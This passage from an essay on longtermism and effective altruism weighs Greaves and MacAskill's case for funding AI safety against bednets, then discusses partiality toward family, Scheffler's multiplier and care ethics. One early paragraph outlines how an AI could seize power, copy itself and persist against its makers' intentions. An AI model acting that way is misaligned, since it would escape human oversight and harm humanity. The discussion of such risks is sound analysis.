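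Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to go much lower. They ask whether you would be as surprised to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems as you would be to win the lottery. But they don't want the argument to depend on such futures, so they run it on three estimates of the number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, well below Newberry's figure of about 10³⁰. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

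### Why the effects need not wash out

A vast future matters to a decision only if the decision can change it, and the foreseeable effects of most actions fade, or "wash out", within a few years. The exceptions involve what Greaves and MacAskill call persistent states, conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival may persist too. A project that makes survival slightly more likely this century therefore raises the chance that anyone is alive in every later century, and its expected value doesn't shrink with distance in time.

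Rule by an AI far more capable than people could also persist, because the AI could copy itself and would never die. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an AI might seize power to pursue goals its makers never intended, or how a dictator might use one to crush all opposition and then hand power to a machine with the same ideology. Such an AI might also govern an enormous population, so an early intervention could affect how well those lives go even if it doesn't change how many there are.

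### What $100 achieves

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard evidence shows what spending on AI safety achieves. Experts tended to put the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction at between 1 and 10 per cent. The two philosophers cut this to 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes. One per cent of 0.1 per cent is 0.001 per cent, or one chance in 100,000. On the restricted estimate:

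10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁹ lives per $1 billion = 100 lives per $100

With 10¹⁸ future lives the same $100 is worth a million lives, and with 10²⁴ it is worth a trillion. Even 100 lives is 4,000 times what $100 spent on bednets achieves. A donor who accepts these inputs and still prefers bednets would have to give a living child at least 4,000 times the weight of a future one, compared with the weight of about 55 needed to favour a comfortable compatriot over a very poor foreigner.

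The paper has similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

| $100 spent on | Lives, if 10²⁴ to come | Lives, if 10¹⁸ | Lives, if 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The estimates for asteroids have the best evidence. The chance that one more than ten kilometres wide hits Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining large asteroids, for at most $1.2 billion, would then cut the risk of extinction by about one in 300 billion. The search would do more good than bednets on the two larger estimates of the future population,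 but about 800 times less on the restricted estimate. Pandemic preparedness also does slightly less good than bednets on the restricted estimate, but it would match them if they saved a life for $5,000, as GiveWell's more recent figures imply.

So for anyone who expects humanity to stay on Earth, the argument depends on AI, where the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill test it with much less favourable inputs. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion averts only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, a twenty-fifth as many as it would if spent on bednets. They consider this combination of inputs unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious.

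Of the two pessimistic inputs, the low risk is the less plausible. A risk of 0.001 per cent is thousands of times lower than 5 per cent, the median answer AI researchers gave in a survey the paper cites. The share of the risk that money can remove is much harder to estimate. With a risk of 0.1 per cent and 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety matches bednets if $1 billion removes one part in 400,000 of the risk, and no existing evidence could distinguish that share from 1 per cent. The 1 per cent guess also dates from a time when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, since later money usually achieves less.

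The same inputs support a case for AI safety that counts only living people. A one-in-100,000 cut in the chance that 8 billion living people die saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the price of saving a life with bednets. If the risk is 1 per cent, at the bottom of the experts' range, the price falls to $1,250 and AI safety saves lives more cheaply than bednets. Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's popular book on longtermism, *What We Owe The Future*, argues that we already have reason to worry about pandemics, wars and advanced AI. Longtermism may give us more reason, but he doubts that it changes the list very much.

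### High risk and a long future

The philosopher David Thorstad, who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, objects to the way longtermists combine a high risk of extinction now with a vast future later. If every century is dangerous, humanity probably won't last long, so getting it through this century does much less good.

If the risk of extinction is a constant *r* per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* more centuries. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives covers 10,000 centuries, which requires an average risk of about one in 10,000 per century. But the paper puts the risk from AI alone at ten times that for the coming century. If the total risk were 1 per cent in every century, we could expect about 100 more centuries, or 10¹² people, and $100 spent on AI safety would save one life instead of 100. At 20 per cent it would save 0.05 lives, twice as many as bednets, and at 50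 per cent it would save 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets. Published estimates of near-term extinction risk range from about 1 to 50 per cent.

Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which risk is high while people learn to live with powerful new technology and then falls to near zero. They note that this is disputed, but even a modest chance that it is true can keep the expected value high. If there is a 1 per cent chance that risk soon falls far enough for 10¹⁴ people to live, those people add 10¹² to the expected total, and $100 is again worth one life. Thorstad's objection therefore makes the numbers much smaller, but it reverses the result only if one is nearly certain that the danger will never pass. Wilkinson, in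 *How to neglect the long term*, mentions the dispute and sides with a reply to Thorstad by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell.

The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden ask whether extinction is special. In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), where contributors to the *Essays* summarise their chapters, Alexandrie explains that they compare the share of future lives that a disaster destroys with the share of present lives. For extinction, both shares are 100 per cent. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity destroys less than a tenth of future lives if the population later recovers. If the population never recovers, a tenth of future lives are lost too, and preventing the disaster does as much good per present life saved as preventing extinction. Of the three population models they examined, only the Malthusian one, in which the population grows back to the number the land can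 feed, guarantees recovery after a disaster that kills people but leaves everything else intact.

Greaves and MacAskill's result has an awkward consequence if one takes it further than they do. A child who dies of malaria is one eight-billionth of humanity. If the population never makes up the loss, the future population also shrinks by one eight-billionth, or 12,500 people on the restricted estimate. Then $100 spent on bednets saves about 310 lives, three times as many as the same sum spent on AI safety. But parents who lose a child often have another, so the population probably recovers at least partly. Greaves and MacAskill leave such effects out of the comparison, and it isn't obvious that the effects are negligible.

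### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

A society that spends $1 billion on AI safety gets a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, but a single donor's chance is far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist who gives $10,000, assuming that $10 billion buys the same one-in-100,000 reduction and that her gift has a proportional effect. They put her chance of making the difference at one in ten billion, but it should be one in 100 billion, because $10,000 is a millionth of $10 billion. Their figure would be right for the $1 billion that they use elsewhere. She can be practically certain that her gift will achieve nothing for the far future, when it could have saved two children from malaria.

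Fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to any certain moderate one. Suppose you can save a thousand people for sure, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Most people would want at least to be allowed to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is one of the most likely places for their argument to fail.

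Avoiding fanaticism has its own drawback, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed with a chain of gambles. An illustrative chain starts with saving a thousand lives for certain. The next option is a 99 per cent chance of saving ten thousand, and each further step cuts the odds by one per cent and multiplies the number of lives by ten. Every gamble looks better than the one before, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Someone who prefers each gamble to its predecessor, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer the last one to the certain thousand. To avoid this, she has to refuse one of the steps, and at that point no increase in the number of lives, however large, can make up for a tiny cut in the odds.

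One could instead let extra lives count for less and less as the total approaches a ceiling. But then the value of saving someone today would depend on how many good lives there have already been, including lives in ancient Egypt that we cannot affect. Hayden Wilkinson used that example in a 2022 defence of fanaticism. Thornley, in a *Summary* of the longtermist argument, cites this defence as a reason to think that we should perhaps be fanatical on balance.

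Greaves and MacAskill also reply that society's odds aren't tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a helmet costs almost nothing. At bednet prices, the $1 billion could save 250,000 people, assuming that the programme could grow that large. A government that spends it on AI safety purely for the far future has a 99.999 per cent chance of giving up those lives without achieving its aim. The individual donor's longer odds seem less of a problem than they first appear, because a million people giving $10,000 each would provide the whole $10 billion. If they all refuse because their own chances are too small, they fail to fund something that they may all think worth funding together.

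It is also unclear whether cautious people should favour the longtermist option. Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion strengthens their case, because preventing catastrophes is a kind of insurance. Richard Pettigrew tests this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, using a decision theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For someone who adds up everybody's pleasure and pain, the worst outcome is a long future full of misery. Extinction is less bad, so enough risk aversion can change the recommendation from delaying extinction to hastening it.

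### Do we know what helps?

We may not even know whether an action helps or harms the far future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. It matters little in everyday choices. Whether you go shopping today or tomorrow will slightly change who meets whom, and after some generations a different set of people will exist. But you have no reason to expect those unforeseeable effects to be better in one case than in the other, so they cancel out in the expected value.

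Possible good and bad effects don't cancel when there are serious reasons to expect both. Greaves and Tarsney discuss economic growth, which might reduce the risk of extinction by getting humanity through the dangerous period sooner, but might also bring on powerful AI before the governments and companies that will control it have improved. They can't tell which effect is larger. On AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that spending is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems fair, but their 1 per cent has to be net of any catastrophes the spending causes. If $1 billion averted 1 per cent of catastrophes and caused 0.9 per cent more, $100 would save an expected 10 lives on the restricted estimate instead of 100. If it caused 1.1 per cent more, $100 would lead to an expected loss of 10 lives on the restricted estimate and 100 billion on the main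 one.

History gives little reason to think that people can deliberately improve the far future. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They answer that a choice can still be rational given what one knows, and that one can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities. This shows that the medieval longtermist could have been rational, but not that the longtermist's money would have done any good. Plant looks for a case in which people deliberately changed the course of history for good, and finds MacAskill's main example, the abolition of slavery, unconvincing. He suspects that other people would have ended slavery anyway, perhaps within decades. Even if abolitionists ended it 300 years sooner, which is a generous guess, that is a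 short time compared with the million years MacAskill has in mind.

A donor who doesn't know what helps can still pay for research or save the money until someone finds out. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out over two centuries, and by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million. Greaves and MacAskill use this to argue that critics have to show that nothing will ever help, not only that nothing available now would. That is a high bar, though a donor whose fund waits two centuries also has to trust whoever runs it then.

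I think the most serious objection comes from philosophers who deny that thin evidence supports any single probability. They would use a range of probabilities, and call one option better than another only if it does better across the whole range. If the range for AI safety includes estimates as low as 0.001 lives per $100, then on this view AI safety is neither better nor worse than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range goes that low, but they are less sure of this than they are that 0.001 would be a bad best guess.

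### People who might never exist

The adviser complained in the memo about "future hypothetical people", and Plant also calls future people hypothetical, but for a philosophical reason. A child in Bengal exists whatever we do, but the existence of almost everyone in the far future depends on how we act. Plant asks whether we can harm such people any more than we can harm James Bond. In his book, MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path, it doesn't matter whether a child steps on it next week or in a hundred years. Plant agrees that the date is irrelevant, but points out that this leaves open whether people count if they might never be born.

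Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails if we discount future wellbeing, even modestly, simply because it is in the future. At 1 per cent a year, with a steady population, the whole future counts for only about as much as the next hundred years, or 10 billion lives. Spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.01 lives, fewer than spending it on bednets. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount. One can also be partial to nearer generations, as one is to kin, though Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would reduce the weight of the far future enough to defeat their argument.

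Jan Narveson gave a better-known reason for doubt. He held that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations isn't a further loss. Most of the value shown in the table for preventing pandemics and asteroid strikes then disappears. Greaves and MacAskill concede this, but reply that the case for work on AI can survive. If an AI-ruled world would have a huge population either way, the choice is between better and worse lives, and a view that is neutral about numbers can still favour the better ones.

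The reply faces the non-identity problem, which arises because our actions change who gets born. Plant gives the example of a policy that results in Bob existing instead of Angela. Bob may be happier than Angela would have been, but the policy didn't make anyone's life better, since Bob would otherwise not have lived. Similarly, the citizens of a well-governed future would be different people from those of a tyranny. If this meant that neither future was better, it would make no difference to our choice today whether the people of the year 3000 flourish or suffer, and hardly anyone believes that. Many philosophers who are neutral about creating good lives also think we should avoid creating miserable ones, and an AI tyranny could contain a great many miserable lives.

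Neutrality about adding good lives also protects the living less than one might expect, as Steele (2022) argues in *Neutrality about creating good lives*. If adding good lives makes the world neither better nor worse, but isn't exactly as good as leaving them out, then adding enough of them can cancel a loss to people alive now, so that the combined change is also neither better nor worse. John Broome calls this "greedy" neutrality. Steele concludes that critics of longtermism do better to challenge its empirical assumptions than to look for an escape in population ethics.

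### From "best" to "ought"

Suppose the far future does contain most of the value at stake. It doesn't follow that anybody has a duty to put it first, since a person may have a prerogative to favour her own life, or face a side constraint on what she does. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from "best" to "ought" with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
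2. The most important decisions people face today are like that.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option close to the best.

By the earlier argument, the options close to the best are those near-best for the far future, so people ought to choose those. The principle closely resembles the weak version of Singer's. Greaves and MacAskill support it with the example of wartime, when most people think that the ordinary freedom to live with one's family or buy luxuries can be overridden. They allow that some prerogatives may hold whatever the stakes, perhaps including the freedom to save one's own child's life. They say in a footnote that the argument does not justify atrocities.

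The second premise best fits decisions in which a person has already settled how much to give away. Switching her donation from bednets to AI safety takes nothing from her family and breaks no side constraint. The loss falls on living children who would have received the nets. This complicates the memo's accusation that effective altruists put both foreigners and future people first, because when money for the future comes out of an existing charitable budget, poor foreigners lose it.

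Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, answers an earlier draft of the paper and grants that the far future may matter most to what is best, but he denies that a duty follows. One reason is an objection to aggregation, that many small benefits may never add up to a duty that outweighs one person's grave need. The other comes from the non-identity problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper illustrates it with Hiroko, who can have a mildly happy child or no child at all. Even if the world would be better with the child in it, few people think she has a duty to have one. Mogensen argues that raising the average wellbeing of future generations is similar because it replaces some possible people with happier ones and makes nobody better off than they would have been.

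Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument has an implausible consequence for climate policy. Almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If we owe nothing to people whose identities depend on our choices, their welfare gives governments no duty to cut emissions, which does seem wrong. But a critic could accept a duty not to leave later generations a damaged world and still deny a duty to make their lives as good as possible, and the longtermist conclusion needs something closer to the second duty.

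Charlotte Unruh, another contributor to the *Essays*, disputes the principle itself. She holds that the duty to help others is limited from the start, so that we must help often enough but needn't choose whatever helps most, even when that would take little sacrifice. Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* responds with a version of Singer's pond. Your finger is on a button that will send a robot to rescue a drowning person, and you lose nothing by pressing it. Chappell thinks it indecent to lift your finger because rescuing people isn't the cause you happen to support. Suppose a second button would fund the arts, and only one of the two will work. Some people may think you are free to choose the arts over one life, but not if the first button would prevent a genocide.

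Chappell's example supports the principle, but the chance of success is much clearer with a button than with a donation to AI safety. He is also willing to give up the word "duty". Good people, he says, want to know what they have most reason to do, not merely what they can get away with. This makes the conclusion easier to accept but also weaker. A donor who prefers bednets would be making a worse choice without doing anything wrong, which is close to MacAskill's idea of effective altruism as a project that people are free to take up.

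How much the argument requires also depends on how many decisions it covers. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case supports only a "minimal" longtermism, which concerns a few technological risks and a few kinds of decision and might require less than 2 per cent of the world's income. After that, the best opportunities could run out and the far future might no longer take priority. A more "expansive" version, in which concern for the far future determines nearly every choice and justifies spending perhaps half of the world's income, would need much more speculative arguments.

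Even the minimal version gives a parent reason to donate more. If $100 is worth 100 lives, then spending it on her daughter's birthday loses as many lives in expectation as leaving 100 children to drown in Singer's pond. Only an absolute prerogative, one that no number of lives can outweigh, would protect her choice. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that morality may cap the total sacrifice it requires. They don't say where the cap lies, but they add that hardly anybody in a rich country is near it.

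## How much more may I give my own family?

Greaves and MacAskill leave open whether a parent may save her own child whatever the stakes. The English radical William Godwin considered a similar question in 1793. He imagined a palace on fire, with time to rescue either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, or a chambermaid. Godwin chose the archbishop, who was about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed would cure thousands of readers of some error or vice. He then supposed that the chambermaid was his own wife or mother, and still chose the archbishop. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'," he asked, that it should overturn the truth? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality groups Godwin with Singer, since both think we owe as much moral attention to distant strangers as to our own relatives.

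In *Political Justice*, Godwin expected the objection that a son owes his father gratitude for his existence and upbringing. He replied that a benefactor deserves esteem for his good will, which is equally admirable whoever received it. If every man ranks his own benefactor above everybody else's, they cannot all be right. This is a good argument against believing that my father is a better man than yours, but a son can pull his father out of a fire without believing that.

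In 1800, three years after the death of his wife, the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, Godwin listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of his book, and credited David Hume with correcting it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he never gave up the example of the burning palace. From the second edition on, he only changed the relative in the fire from a mother to a father. He maintained that such extraordinary cases would hardly disturb family affection in ordinary life, and regretted only that he hadn't used the more persuasive example of Brutus, who had his two sons executed.

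Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, raised an objection that no softening of this kind can answer. He considered a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man first asks himself whether morality permits him to prefer her, and saves her after deciding that it does, he has done the right thing but has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes the problem as alienation, in which a moral principle comes between us and the people we love. The objection applies to Godwin, but also to a husband who gives his wife a thousand times the weight of a stranger and saves her because the calculation favours her.

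Troy Jollimore goes further than Williams and thinks that the wife's danger should drive everything else from her husband's mind. Raja Halwani, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019), finds this terrible. The husband can act because his wife is drowning without that thought shutting out all others. If it did, he might tip a child off a raft to make room for her.

A less drastic answer to Williams's complaint draws on the philosopher Brad Hooker's distinction between using impartiality to make each decision and using it to assess the rules people live by. A husband can ask beforehand whether everyone has good reason to accept a rule that lets people save their own spouses first, so he needn't ask when his wife is drowning. The complaint also has less force when the choice is about money, as most conflicts between family and strangers in a rich country are. Parents don't love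 their children any less because they compare the cost of a bigger house with the cost of a university education.

### Permission or duty?

Being permitted to favour my family is different from being required to. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the example of someone who can make either an old friend happier by two units or a stranger happier by five. Most people would permit either choice. But a father who leaves his daughter in the river to save two strangers seems to have wronged her, and in experiments people tend to think worse of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative. A personal prerogative explains why someone may favour her friend, but we need a special obligation to explain the wrong done to the daughter.

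Special obligations are stronger than general duties to help in several ways, which Lange takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. They require more of us, so I might have to risk drowning to save my child but not to save a stranger. They usually take priority, so I should help my sister before a stranger even if the stranger's need is somewhat more urgent. And they may justify some harm to third parties, if that is the only way to get my sister something she badly needs.

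Philosophers disagree about where this extra strength comes from. Williams appealed to what he called ground projects, the commitments that give a person's life its meaning and make her who she is. A morality that required her to abandon them whenever a stranger stood to gain more would take away much of her reason for living. This is a good defence of a permission to favour one's family, but a weak defence of a duty to do so. If my project is playing the drums, I may do that instead of something more useful, but I may also give it up tomorrow, whereas parents may not give up their children so casually. One can reply that a family is a joint project whose members owe things to each other, but a newborn has no projects, and its parents already owe it a great deal.

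Scheffler and Niko Kolodny appeal instead to the value of the relationship. Part of valuing a friendship is seeing my friend's needs as giving me reasons that other people's needs don't. This explains why I can't just walk away from her. Simon Keller objects that a father at his daughter's hospital bed is thinking about her, not their relationship. He thinks the father's reasons come from the daughter's own value, and that the relationship is a background condition that makes her value a reason for him in particular. This better fits what the father feels, but the child in the next bed is just as valuable. Critics object that Keller explains the father's preference only by denying that the other child has any claim on him.

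The appeal to relationships explains duties best of these accounts, but it doesn't show that we owe strangers little. In *Getting Good*, the journalist Harry Levov (2026) remembers first hearing the story of Singer's pond as a young farm worker and wondering why he should send money halfway across the world to a child with whom he had "no connection". Many people react in the same way. But if relationships create *extra* duties, I still owe that child whatever I owe anybody, which might be a lot.

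Impartialists have two objections to special obligations. The first is that many of them bind people who never agreed to them, since nobody chooses their parents. Most people will accept the reply that some duties don't depend on consent, because they already think we owe something to a stranger drowning in a pond. The second objection is about fairness. Lange illustrates it with a society of three people, A, B and C. When A and B become close, they gain a rewarding friendship and also a stronger claim on each other's help. C, who already had no friend, now comes last whenever A or B must choose whom to help. Defenders answer that A and B owe each other more without owing C any less. That may be true of their duties, but C still gets less help if A has a fixed amount of money and spends it on B.

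### Does impartial concern already favour the family?

A consequentialist can say that there is no conflict, because looking after your own family is usually the best thing you can do for the world. You know what your children need, you are there when they need it, and they would suffer if you treated them like anybody else's. Frank Jackson compared this to policing a football match. An inspector who cares equally about everyone in the stadium may still do better to give each officer a section of the crowd than to let them all roam wherever they see trouble. Godwin saw some truth in a similar argument, that as society then stood, each man should provide for his wife and children first, so that every needy person would have a claim on somebody.

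Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984 with the example of Juan and Linda, a married couple who live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week Linda seems low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton grants that sending the money might have done more good. But he thinks a wise consequentialist would still want to be someone like Juan, because people who can love without calculating usually do more good over their lives than people who can't.

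This argument is persuasive about time and attention, since no charity can put your daughter to bed for you. It is much less persuasive about money because, as Singer argued, fast transport and relief workers have largely removed the advantage of being close by. If an operation for your daughter costs as much as saving ten other children, it isn't the best use of the money, however well you know her. Lange also objects that an argument of this kind never simply permits people to favour their families. It requires them to do so when that is best for everyone and forbids it otherwise. Railton's Juan may have an admirable character, but by Railton's standard his trip was still the wrong act.

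### A multiplier on one's own concerns

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposed that people may favor their own concerns whether or not this is best for everyone. People naturally care about their own lives and attachments far out of proportion to their importance in the world as a whole, and he thought morality should reflect this. Each person may multiply the weight her own concerns would have in an impartial sum by some number, M. She may choose an outcome that is worse overall as long as others lose no more than M times what she would otherwise lose. To make a friend two units happier instead of making a stranger five units happier, she needs an M of at least 2.5.

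Suppose your daughter will die without a $50,000 operation. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, the same money would save ten other children, so you may pay for the operation if M is at least 10. At $4,100 a life, the average for GiveWell's grants over the years, M must be at least about 12. Few parents would think either value too high.

Smaller expenses are harder to justify. The $100 spent on a birthday party is a fiftieth of what it takes to save a child's life. Donating it instead would do about 2.5 units of good on GiveWell's scale, where 1 is the value of doubling someone's consumption for a year. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra $100 is worth about 0.003 on the same scale to a household living on $50,000 a year, so M would have to be about 880 to justify the party. Income is a poor guide to what a party means to a six-year-old, but even if the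 party is worth ten times as much as this estimate, M has to be 88, almost nine times the M that would justify saving her life.

Ordinary spending on oneself gives similar results. On the same curve, a donor with multiplier M should keep giving cash to people who live on $500 a year until she has M times $500 a year left. If M is 20, someone who earns $100,000 should keep $10,000. To keep $90,000 she needs an M of 180, or more if she could give to a malaria charity instead. This supports a point in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a 2023 collection of essays by critics of effective altruism. The review points out that even people who put their own families far ahead of strangers should, in most cases, still give away some of their salary.

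A parent who adopts an M of 880 to justify birthday parties may also let 880 other children die to save her own. Some parents would accept that, but it is odd that justifying the party takes a larger M than justifying the operation. This suggests that people who favour their families don't apply a constant weight. They seem to keep part of their lives out of the calculation.

In 1984 Shelly Kagan pointed out another problem with Scheffler's proposal. If M allows me to keep $5,000 that would have saved a stranger, it also allows me to kill a stranger to gain $5,000, because my gain and the stranger's loss are the same in both cases. Scheffler could block this with a side constraint against killing, but he had argued that nobody had found a good justification for such constraints.

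### When millions of lives are on the other side

Whatever the value of M, some number of strangers outweighs one's child. This matters in practice because, on the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill give for work on AI safety, a parent faces a choice between her child and that many strangers whenever she pays for anything.

| What else the $50,000 could do | Smallest M that permits the daughter's operation |
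|---|---|
| Prevent malaria, at $5,000 a life | 10 |
| Fund AI safety, if 10¹⁴ people are still to come | 50,000 |
| Fund AI safety, if 10¹⁸ | 500 million |
| Fund AI safety, if 10²⁴ | 500 trillion |

One can reject the estimates, and there are good reasons to doubt them. But a parent's right to save her child shouldn't depend on how many people will live in the Solar System in a million years. Anyone who agrees needs a reason to limit the calculation other than doubt about the estimates.

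A mother could give certain duties unlimited weight, so that no number of strangers would outweigh her daughter's life. But then even a one-in-a-billion improvement in her daughter's chances of survival would have unlimited weight, and she would have to buy the safest car on the market, and then an even safer one, before she gave a dollar to anybody else. No parent lives like that, since even driving a child to the beach carries some risk. She could limit the duty to emergencies in which her daughter will probably die without her, but then she has to say how probable, and a tiny change in the odds will decide whether the duty has unlimited or ordinary weight. I might be able to accept a blurred line there. It is harder to accept that the duty would outweigh anything on the other side, since most people would give way at some point, perhaps if they were certain to save a billion lives.

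The cap on total sacrifice that Greaves and MacAskill mention works differently, by limiting how much anyone can be morally required to give up over a lifetime. An example that the philosopher Travis Timmerman gave in 2015 makes this attractive. Every day Lisa passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child in it, and every night the ponds fill with children again. If Singer's principle is right, she should spend the rest of her life pulling out children and do nothing else. Timmerman thinks that she may, at least once, leave a child to drown and go to the theatre. James Griffin similarly argued that moral rules have to suit creatures like us, who are partial by nature, and that nothing beyond normal human motivation can be a duty.

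But a cap permits Lisa's evening at the theatre only because she has already saved a great many children, so it does little for anyone who has saved none. It also protects everything a person has left equally once she reaches it. She may refuse to sell her jewellery to save a stranger, just as she may refuse to give up her daughter's operation, though her reasons don't seem equally good. And a cap that ignored the stakes entirely would let her refuse to prevent a genocide if doing so would take her slightly over it.

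The remaining option, which most effective altruists use, is a separate altruistic budget. A person decides how much money and time to devote to doing good and spends it strictly impartially, but she doesn't have to be impartial in the rest of her life. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, suggests that people who believe in special obligations could meet those first and then do as much good as possible with what remains. He is drawn to utilitarianism, so he offers this as a compromise for people who are not.

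Giving What We Can's pledge is a budget of this kind. A couple who earn $100,000 and give a tenth of it to a malaria charity save about two lives a year. They can spend the other $90,000 on things like piano lessons without comparing them with bednets. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has described doing something similar with his time. He tries to meet ordinary standards of decency first, then pursue his more debatable aims. He wouldn't steal money for GiveWell's recommended charities, or miss an important family event to get more work done, even if the event meant little to him.

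A budget answers Williams's complaint, because nobody has to do a calculation before kissing their children goodnight. It also limits the influence of the trillions of future lives, which can affect where the tenth goes but not how the rest is spent. The weak point is the size of the budget. If the couple gave half their income, they would save eight more people every year, and nothing in the pledge shows why they don't have to. Pearlman, in *Solidarity Over Charity*, suspects that organisations ask for a tenth because few people would agree to more, not because they think a tenth is enough. Chappell's compromise also assumes that special obligations are limited in scope. A parent who thinks she owes her children every advantage that money can buy will never have anything left to give.

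A fixed budget also stays the same however much good the money does. If the couple learned that their money could save a thousand times as many lives as they had thought, it would be strange for them not to consider giving more. The stakes-sensitivity argument relies on that thought. A budget can grow with the stakes, but then we again have to ask how quickly it should grow and whether any part of family life is protected from that growth. A budget doesn't establish that families have a legitimate claim, so I think it works best as a rule for people who have already decided that theirs do.

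### Care and mutual aid

Critics still cite Singer as the best-known example of someone who gave his family more than his principles allowed. In the 1990s he helped to pay for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. When a journalist asked him in 1999 how he reconciled this with his principles, he said that it was "probably not the best use you could make of my money".

Carol J. Adams, who edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* with Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, thinks Singer did the right thing but failed to understand why. Adams writes from the tradition of care ethics, in which moral life begins with particular relationships of dependence. In her view, Singer's mother had cared for him and their lives were bound up together, so he had a responsibility to her that needed no further justification. Another contributor, Krista Hiddema, defends spending $600,000, enough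 to save 120 people at $5,000 a life, to diagnose cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion.

The reviewer replies that nursing care in Britain cost about £800 a week on average, or about £200,000 over five years, which effective altruists thought would prevent the deaths of fifty children. These are national averages from around 2023, and Singer may have spent a very different sum. Even if the care was worth as much to an old woman as having her life saved, M would have to be 50 to justify the spending, or about 530 using GiveWell's lower weight for people over eighty. The reviewer allows that Singer may have been permitted to spend the money, but thinks such figures should make anyone hesitate.

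According to the reviewer, effective altruists have sympathy for more people, and since they can't help everyone, they need some way to choose. This appealing description doesn't fit the lower concern for friends and family that Law and colleagues found. Sympathy for everyone also isn't quite what care ethicists mean by care, which usually requires direct attention to the particular person. A donor who reads a cost-effectiveness estimate is attending to an average. GiveWell's survey of what poor people in Ghana and Kenya value goes some way towards meeting this requirement, but sitting with a sick person meets it much more fully.

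The reviewer's stronger point is that inequality makes it more harmful for people to care mainly for those close to them. If everyone had roughly the same amount of money, this would do little harm. But when the rich mostly know other rich people, it keeps money among the rich. Families like Singer's then constantly face a choice between a parent's comfort and other people's children, not only in rare tragedies. Care ethics needs an answer to this, and "I have a responsibility to my mother" is only a partial one because it leaves out how large that responsibility is.

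Pearlman defends partiality to a community instead of a family. In a mutual aid network, people, usually from the same area, give each other money, goods and help. The Black Panther Party organised mutual aid in the last century, and many neighbourhoods did during the pandemic. Pearlman imagines meeting a homeless man called John on a freezing day, when the night shelter is closed. For $8 you could buy him a hot drink and a sandwich, or treat nine children abroad for parasitic worms. Pearlman thinks that you may help John, and that a theory on which this is wrong overlooks the value of solidarity and care, which are good in themselves even when they achieve nothing measurable.

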